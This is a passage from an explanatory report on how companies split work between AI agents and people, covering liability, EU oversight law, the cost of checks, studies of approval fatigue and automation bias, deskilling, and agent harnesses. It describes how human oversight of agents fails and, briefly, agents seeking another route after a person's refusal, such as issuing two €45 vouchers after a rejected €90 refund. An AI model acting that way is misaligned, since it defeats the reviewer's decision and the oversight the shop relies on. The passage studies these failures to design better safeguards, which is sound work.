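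In the DeepMind framework, Tomašev and colleagues want long chains of agents to have fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authorization from a person. An agent has no money and can't be sued, so it can accept liability only if a company takes on that liability for it. In practice, accepting liability would mean a contract between companies.

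Responsibility within a company can be unclear too. James Cook of IBM, interviewed in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), gives the example of an agent that answers staff questions. Asked about parental leave, the agent may explain the policy, calculate the employee's entitlement, suggest a plan and file the request. If it gets any of these wrong, the mistake could belong to the personnel department, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever runs the leave process. Cook wants the company to make the ownership clear. It would be sensible to do so before allowing the agent to file anything, because the owner is the one with a reason to ask whether the agent needs that permission.

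### What European law requires of people

The law limits which decisions an agent can make alone, however capable it is. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally prohibited companies from leaving a decision about a person entirely to a machine if the decision has legal effects or affects that person in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

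Refusing someone credit is usually significant enough to count, but refusing €30 for a vase probably isn't. The rule can still cover a company that puts a person at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment and in assessing creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the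 system. The designers have to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system could comply while acting on its own most of the time, as long as someone can step in.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

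Neither article covers an ordinary refund desk very well, and neither would have protected PocketOS, whose agent was repairing software rather than making decisions about people. A company can therefore comply with both and still leave a powerful token in a text file. The legal duties also assume that a person who can intervene will notice when to do so, and experiments need to test that assumption.

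### What restrictions cost

Every restriction on an agent costs something, and some cost more than they save. Suppose a shop has a clerk check each refund the agent approves, which takes two minutes and costs €0.80. The agent wrongly approves 1% of refunds, the clerk catches half of these errors, and each one that gets through loses the shop the full refund. The clerk's check therefore saves an average of 0.5% of the refund, which exceeds €0.80 only when the refund is larger than €160. On a €40 refund, the shop spends €0.80 to save an average of €0.20. If the agent's error rate halves, the break-even point rises to €320. Counting the customer's wait as a cost would raise it further.

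Tomašev and colleagues accept that checking adds delay and expense, and would let short, low-stakes, predictable tasks bypass most of their framework. But they want checks to be mandatory for some tasks, such as financial transactions, because agents competing on speed and price would otherwise have a reason to skip them. The refund calculation suggests that the minimum check required should depend on the size of the transaction, with code checking the small ones.

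Delays can also confuse people. After Railway introduced its 48-hour hold, a customer reported that deletions weren't working, because the volumes still appeared in the list. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon later acknowledged that the deletions had worked and that the customer had kept repeating them needlessly. This is trivial compared with losing a database, but a company that adds twenty such holds will confuse many users, and some will look for a way around them.

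Waiting for approval can cause a loss that nobody can reverse. If an agent notices at night that a thief is using a customer's account, and the only person who can approve a block is asleep, the goods the thief ordered may ship before that person wakes up. The shop could let the agent freeze the account immediately, since unfreezing it is easy, but leave the decision to close it to a person.

A more fundamental objection is that people make irreversible mistakes too. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, meant to clear a standby copy of a database but deleted the live one. GitLab lost about six hours of data. The confusion was much the same as at PocketOS, but no agent was involved. If an agent gets an irreversible decision wrong 1% of the time and a clerk gets it wrong 2% of the time, reserving the decision for clerks doubles the errors. Reserving it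 for a person may still be right where the law requires that, but irreversibility alone is not a good enough reason.

A better reason for holding agents to tighter limits than clerks is that agents work fast and repeat their mistakes. A clerk who misunderstands the returns policy might make ten bad decisions before a colleague notices, while a thousand copies of an agent with the same misunderstanding can make ten thousand. So there is a case for limiting how much an agent can do in an hour or a day, even where it makes fewer errors per decision than a clerk.

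The shop should probably restrict the most destructive actions for people as well as the agent. Neither the agent nor a tired clerk needs to be able to erase the order records with one command. The shop can hold every deletion for 48 hours, keep a backup that the same credentials can't reach, and require a second person to confirm, whether the agent or a person requested the deletion.

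## Do people catch the errors they are asked to check?

Having a second person confirm every deletion protects the shop's records only if she reads what she confirms. Likewise, the clerk who approves large refunds and the supervisor who can take over a chat can catch errors only if they read what they are checking.

### Four roles for a person

People work with an agent in at least four ways, and errors get past them for different reasons in each:

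| Role | At the refund desk | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | A clerk judges the photographs herself | She misjudges them |
| Deciding with advice | A clerk sees the agent's recommendation, then decides | She follows bad advice or rejects good advice |
| Approving single actions | A clerk clicks "allow" before each payment | She doesn't read the request, or it leaves out the deciding fact |
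| Supervising many runs | A supervisor watches thirty chats and can step in | She watches the wrong chat, or steps in too late |

People who carefully review an agent's code may not check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. These actions include running commands and reading files, which can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews.

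Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The 61% figure is rough because volunteers reported their own habits. But Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both roles, so the mismatch can't come from comparing careful people with careless ones.

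### Deciding with a machine's advice

There is much more research on advice than on approval. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together, which gave 370 effect sizes (standardised comparisons). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the machine's input.

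The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with a machine scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine.

Results varied a lot around these averages. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better performer. When they created something, such as text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. The gain on creative tasks could be chance, because it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Whether people or the machine did better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above them, and when the machine was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the machine.

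One group of researchers had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

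A reviewer can correct the machine's errors, but she can also overturn its right answers. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *q* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Her review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *q* > *a* × *s*.

In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors per 100 pictures and people raised the number of correct answers by 17, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. In the hotel task, people spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. Automation bias lowers *q*, and distrust of the machine raises *s*.

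The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. Suppose the refund agent gets 990 of 1,000 routine claims right. A clerk who corrects half of its 10 errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its good decisions will fix 5 claims and spoil about 10. The earlier estimate that a check pays for itself on refunds above €160 was based on a clerk who never overturns a good decision.

Newer studies mostly confirm the 2024 result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of 0.35.

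In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its answers made no clear difference, but in the newer studies people gained more when it did. The 2024 result for tasks at which people were better looks less certain now, because in the newer studies combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI was better.

The newer combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This modestly supports dividing the work instead of having a person check the AI's complete answer. But the studies being compared also differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

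If a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone, that is a reason to drop the review only if the shop knows which one is better and is free to use it alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and on average people do better with the AI's help.

### Approving one action after another

A coding agent on a cautious setting asks for permission before it runs a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

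Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue.

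The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, though a full comparison would also count the harmless commands that the testers and the check each wrongly blocked. Even so, people would have to do several times better than 13.6% before a shop could rely on their approval.

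Adding a person to the automated check wouldn't have helped much. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the check's, we would expect them to have caught about 16. They did worse on the commands the check missed than on the commands as a whole, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to detect.

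People miss errors partly because approval requests are badly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products are a raw command on a single line.

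Even a clear description of the action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, a €90 refund looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know it is the third one on the same order.

People do object when they are given something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, so the two rates don't measure attention alone. But a plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and it is easier to read than fifty commands.

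### Watching instead of approving

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

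Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the data don't include errors that users failed to notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

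Interruption rates in Claude Code are weak evidence about how well people supervise many customer chats at once. A developer watching her own session knows what she asked for, but a supervisor of thirty refund chats doesn't have that knowledge. If each chat produces a message every two minutes, she has four seconds per message and can't read them all. She needs a program to flag the chats that need attention, and its alerts may come too late, as they perhaps did for the Alibaba workers who took over chats with frustrated customers.

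### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gets worse the longer people do it. A reviewer needs attention, an understanding of what the agent has been doing, and skill at the task. But an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them, and she is usually doing her own work at the same time. She therefore starts to approve by rule of thumb, for instance because a plan is well written. She also does less of the task herself, so she gradually loses the skill to judge it. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use agents.

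Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't measure it. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next model on it. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and the next reviewer will find it harder to stay critical.

The claim about attention is well supported, including by the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. But that fall happened within single sessions, so it was probably due to fatigue or habit, and a break might reverse it. Loss of skill would take longer to develop, and a break wouldn't reverse it.

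The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

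Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres had room for more patients. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. The patients also differed between the periods, and adjusting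 for the recorded differences may not have fully corrected for this.

Another result weakens the case that lost skill is the full explanation. In the second period, examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% doctors had achieved without it. The difference could be due to chance, or the patients or the pace of work may have changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

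| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. The trial could have missed a small change, particularly because some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), followed six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

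The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it, which is different from forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. If a shop's agent broke down one morning, the situation would be closer to the Polish one, because the clerks would have relied on the agent the day before.

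The evidence therefore supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim about attention better than their claim about permanent loss of skill. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for someone to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act. The difference is real, but the experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more may be adapting to it. A fall in human involvement also does not always mean that oversight has failed. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent may ask for less help because it needs less.

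### What a reviewer needs

People can review well in the right conditions. In the bird task, they saw the picture itself, were better at the task than the AI, and could overrule it. A shop that wants its clerks to catch errors has to give them similar conditions and enough time.

A clerk who needs two minutes to check a refund claim can check at most 240 in an eight-hour day. If 400 arrive, she will have to skim. It is probably better for code to pick the 200 that most need a person, by size or by the agent's past error rate on that kind of claim, and let the rest through without a clerk's approval. Skimming a claim costs the shop wages and gives the false impression that somebody checked it.

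The clerk also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, including any earlier refunds on the order and the customer's own message and photographs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that they don't just settle on the first answer they see. But the clerk then does the whole task, so the shop saves no work. This makes more sense for large refunds or a random sample than for every claim.

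A clerk has to be skilled enough at the particular kind of claim, which the shop can check by testing her and the agent separately on the same cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, clerks were better than the agent at suspected fraud, so it is reasonable to let them overrule it there. The agent was better on routine claims, where a clerk's veto could easily do more harm than good. Giving clerks some claims to handle without the agent, as Bainbridge's advice implies, also lets the shop see whether their error rate is changing.

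Finally, a clerk's refusal has to stop what she objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If a clerk rejects a €90 refund and the agent then issues two €45 vouchers, her decision has achieved nothing. The payment code should record the refusal against the order and block anything with the same effect until a person reopens the claim. The clerk also needs to be able to refuse without being penalised. If the shop ranks clerks by how many claims they close in an hour, a careful clerk will rank low. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and not letting people review requests they would benefit from approving.

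The shop can test whether all this works by planting errors, as they also suggest. It could add some wrong recommendations to the clerk's queue, with payments disabled for those claims, and count how many she catches. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If she catches 10 of them, her true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Catching 50 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. The shop should tell clerks that it does this, although knowing may make them more alert than usual. If they still catch only one planted error in ten, the shop should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

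## How do organisations divide the work, and when do they change the division?

Most organisations that run agents rely on people's approval, despite its weaknesses. The fullest account of what they do is *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen teams had an agent in everyday use and six were running pilots with real users. The group also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers of 86 whose systems were in everyday use or in pilots with real users.

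### Short runs on a fixed route

Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's cover, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task, but it can't skip one or change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it restricted the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the live system.

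In the survey, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being correct, about 90% of runs are still correct after five steps and 82% after ten. Only 60 people answered this question, so even if they were a perfectly random sample, the true share of agents that run for at most ten steps could be anywhere between about 56% and 79%.

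The teams said they kept runs short because the problems were complicated, the models' plans were unpredictable, and long runs took too much time. They also wanted experts to be able to follow the work. Many had fitted an agent into an existing business process, so their division of labour was partly inherited from a time when people did everything. That is an understandable way to start, but it is a weak reason to keep the same division.

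Teams also limited what their agents could access or change. One agent that investigates faults writes bug reports for engineers and cannot change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Several teams released their agents to their own staff first, because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was usually nearby. Checking takes time, but 66% of teams in the survey could tolerate waiting minutes or longer for a response. Some teams reported that an agent taking minutes was still about ten times faster than the people it helped.

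Organisations often had little measurement behind these arrangements. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the job. Sometimes there is little good feedback to use. The insurance team learns of a mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed, which may be long after the agent has run.

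Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew and found others through them. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and company policies limited who could talk to them. The researchers ask readers not to treat their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The sample also contains only agents that reached at least a pilot, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for advice. If the abandoned agents also ran on fixed routes, fixed routes don't explain why the others survived. The study is good evidence of what careful teams did with the models of 2025 and why they thought it wise.

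### What the later surveys add

Later surveys mostly found the same caution. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, June 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers. Their use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most of their organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

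Retailers seem to be especially cautious. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of the retailers it surveyed let agents look things up but not act, as did every wholesale firm and 85% of construction firms. But in a survey covered by Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), over half of the 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. The surveys asked different people different questions, and "can act on its own" might mean anything from sending a reminder to moving money.

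The most striking recent figure comes from the news site VentureBeat, which asks its readers every month about testing agents. One question is whether their organisation lets agents make some changes to live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, with no human review, or is building towards that within a year. In Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, the share answering yes falls from 75% in July to 56% in August. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) had put it at about two-thirds in June, so a reader might see a rise followed by a collapse. But the June figure appears to cover all respondents, while the other two leave out organisations that don't deploy agents:

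| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Yes, as a share of everyone | 66% | | 47% |
| Yes, as a share of those deploying agents | | 75% | 56% |

The July sample size comes from Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). On a consistent base, there is no sign of a rise, and the fall is 19 percentage points whichever base one uses. That would be too large to be chance if the samples were random, but they weren't, because different readers chose to answer each month. The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though the fall among those people alone was even larger, from 88% to 61%. So the August respondents were probably more cautious than the earlier ones, but it is much less certain that companies in general changed their minds within a few weeks.

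They had some reason for caution. Among the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or similar feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year.

### A supplier changes its mind

Suppliers have changed the division too. In the earlier version of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for companies to build agents, a model chose every action in response to the user's latest message. A slight change in wording could make the agent handle the same request differently. The agent sometimes lost details the user had already given, or went back to a step the user had finished. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls. Companies in regulated industries also could not show that each case had followed the required process.

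In February 2026, Salesforce released a version in which developers write a script and mark which parts run as code and which go to the model. Salesforce advises them to write whatever they can as code, much as Qi and colleagues recommend. In its example of a bank transfer, the model talks to the customer, and code checks that both accounts and a valid amount are present, that the amount is within the limit and that the balance covers it. Until every check passes, the platform leaves the transfer function off the list of tools the model receives, so the model can't call it, whatever the customer says. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that makes the function available, because that would bring back the unpredictability the checks are meant to remove.

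Scripts can introduce errors of their own. One block of code runs before each round of the model's reasoning, and a single message from a customer can set off several rounds, so a payment placed in that block might go out twice. Another block runs checks after the model answers, but if a developer has chosen to show an action's result directly to the user, the platform ends the round early and skips those checks.

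Salesforce is describing its own product, and it supports its argument with reasons and examples rather than error rates from before and after the change. Its account is useful mainly as a list of what went wrong when a model controlled everything.

### Turning an agent's runs into code

Salesforce's developers have to decide in advance where the code should end. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that makes this decision gradually, from experience. It deals with tens of thousands of incidents a month in a large cloud network, and it runs each one in one of three ways:

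| Kind of run | What the model does | Runs that can be reproduced | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses the steps, within limits | About 50% | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies at certain steps in a fixed order | About 90% | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Deterministic | Nothing | 100% | None |

A procedure moves down the table like this:

1. An incident that matches no existing procedure goes to an agent. The agent can read whatever it needs, but must wait for a person's approval before changing anything. The system records every tool call.
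2. If the fix works, software turns the record into a template. It puts the calls in order, finds the points where the agent's choice depended on a result, and works out which steps need the output of which others. It replaces details such as the device's name with blanks, and marks where a person gave approval.
3. After at least 10 successful runs, the template can become a hybrid procedure. At least 90% of the runs must have followed the same sequence of actions, with no safety violations and no recent case of a person overruling the agent. Where the model always gave the same classification, a rule replaces it. Where its reasoning varied but the outcome didn't, it keeps a narrow prompt. The new version must pass tests that software generates from the earlier runs.
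4. After at least 50 successful hybrid runs, the procedure can become ordinary code. The model's classifications must have been at least 99% consistent, and the rules must cover every variation in the inputs so far. The code must pass all the tests without the model, and a person must review its logic.
5. If a procedure fails, breaks a safety rule or stops passing its tests, the system automatically moves it back up the table.

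Malik gives an example of the last step. An update to the firmware, a device's built-in software, changed how network equipment formatted the result of a command. The deterministic procedure could no longer read the result and failed. The system moved the procedure back to hybrid, where a model could interpret the new format, and made it deterministic again after a series of executions without errors.

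That failure was easy to detect because the code stopped. Automatic demotion protects only against changes that can be detected. If the update had kept the format but reported the delay in microseconds instead of milliseconds, the code would have kept running and produced the wrong result. Tests built from old runs might well have passed too, since they contain old reports.

Meeting the promotion thresholds is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Ten runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%, and fifty rule out only those above about 6%. At 50 runs, the 99% requirement allows no disagreements, since a single one would give 98%, but a model can be consistently wrong. Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a procedure too early, and relies on demotion and the human review to limit the damage. Teams can change the default thresholds,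 and should probably raise them where mistakes would be serious.

Over eight months, the share of deterministic runs rose from zero to about 45%. By the end, about 30% of runs were hybrid and 25% still needed an agent. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by at least 40%. The new mix alone would produce about the same saving per incident, because a hybrid run uses about a tenth of the tokens of an agent run. The average cost should fall to 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28 of its original level, a drop of 72%.

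The claim about safety has less support. Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because code is easier to reproduce and check in advance, but code with a wrong rule will also repeat the same mistake. The system wrongly applied a fix in under 5% of cases, with no harm visible to customers. This is reassuring, but there was no control group to show what would have happened had the agents kept doing the work. Malik is also the paper's only author and works for the one organisation it covers. The method works only for problems that recur.

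If an agent at a refund desk finds 50 times that the courier has recorded a parcel as lost, and clerks approve the refund every time, the shop can write a rule for lost parcels and stop paying for a model to reach the same result. The shop will probably never be able to write such a rule for disputes over cracked vases, because no rule covers every photograph of a crack.

### Does a better model earn more freedom?

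Under Malik's system, a procedure gains autonomy through its own results, and switching to a more capable model isn't enough to increase it. This fits the evidence that average scores are poor predictors of performance in a workplace. A new model might be much better at mathematics but no better at noticing that a gift's recipient isn't the person who paid.

Others worry about the opposite mistake, where a team scripts every step because its model keeps losing track of the steps, then keeps the script after a newer model no longer has that problem. The team doesn't notice because it never sees what the newer model would do without the script. Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that this happens.

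*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared two harnesses for machine-learning engineering. One searches through a tree of alternative solutions, while the other lets the model work in a single session. Weaker models did better with the tree search, but with stronger models the single session matched or beat it. The paper hypothesises that this is because developers now train models inside coding harnesses, so the models have already learned to plan, run and debug their work without the harness making them do it.

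On research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in a minimal harness than in any with more features. A weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in all of them. A team that tested its harness designs only on the weaker model would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered, and might then have picked a harness that lowered the stronger model's scores.

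The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) shows a different pattern. GPT-4o's reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. So it is unclear whether the harness matters more or less as models improve, particularly since the second range mixes two models. But GPT-4o's best score came with Agentless, a deliberately narrow harness, which suggests that tight scripting was a sensible choice for the models of its day.

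But there is also evidence that the harness matters. *Harness^2* (2026) raised the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash on code, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8 by improving its harness. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, the benchmark Rabanser and colleagues used. A good harness can't make up for a weak model, though. *RIFT* (2026), which has agents rebuild simulated worlds as code, ran three other models in Claude Code, the harness used by the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5. They averaged between 18 and 44 points, while Opus 5.5 scored 56.

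These results are easier to reconcile when the parts of a harness are measured separately. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, but the general instructions in the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. In *Harness^2*, removing the prompts from the improved harness lowered the score by 1.5 points, and removing its skills (reusable guidance for particular kinds of work) lowered it by 5.3. Two experiments don't settle the question, but general advice on how to proceed may be the first part of a harness that a strong model stops needing. The model would still need to be given specific facts, such as which courier has been crushing boxes.

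These comparisons aren't evidence about permissions, because benchmarks count finished tasks. A cap on refunds never helps to finish a task, so a harness without the cap will score at least as well. *Harness Engineering* similarly notes that companies need safety features that benchmarks don't measure. Teams can resolve much of the dispute by separating limits on what the agent may do from instructions on how to do it. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, draws this distinction from a conversation with engineers at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft sends issues involving fraud or safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes with the rest, because a tightly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lorica also warns that most published results on such deployments come from suppliers or the companies themselves.

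Permissions can go out of date as well. For example, as an agent makes fewer errors on refunds, a clerk's check is worth its cost only for larger refunds. Requiring a track record before granting autonomy can also keep an agent from ever gaining it, because an agent that never judges disputes can't build a record on them.

The shop can avoid this problem by running the agent in the background. A clerk decides each dispute as usual and the agent decides it separately, but only the clerk's decision takes effect. With 200 disputes a day, the shop would have 300 comparisons within two days. Where the two disagree, a second clerk should review the claim without knowing who made which decision, since the first clerk is sometimes wrong. The second clerk should also review a random sample of the claims on which they agree, because both can make the same mistake. The trial requires some model fees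 and a few hours of work, and it puts no customer at risk. A new model is a good reason to run such a trial, and the shop should wait for the results before extending any permissions.

### What should reopen the question

When a new model comes out, an organisation should also recheck the work the agent already does. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had to keep an old model running beside the new one because its prompts and tests had been built around the old model's behaviour and the upgrade broke them. A shop should rerun its stored test claims before it switches models, and pin the model's version in the harness so that the supplier can't change it. The track record of steps in ordinary code still holds, since those steps don't use a model.

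New inputs can make a good division of work unsuitable even if nobody changes the software, as happened with the firmware update. If the shop starts selling glass tables, its 300 clean test claims about vases are little evidence of how well the agent will handle claims about tables. The safest course is to treat these as a new kind of claim, with clerks deciding them and the agent running in the background until it has a record on table claims.

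Changing a rule is riskier because it makes old evidence misleading. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. The programmer changes one number in the code, but the agent's prompt may still contain a sample letter that promises 30 days. Any tests that software generated from old runs now mark the wrong answer as correct. The shop has to find every place where the old rule still appears and discard the affected records, including the clerks' past decisions if it uses them as examples.

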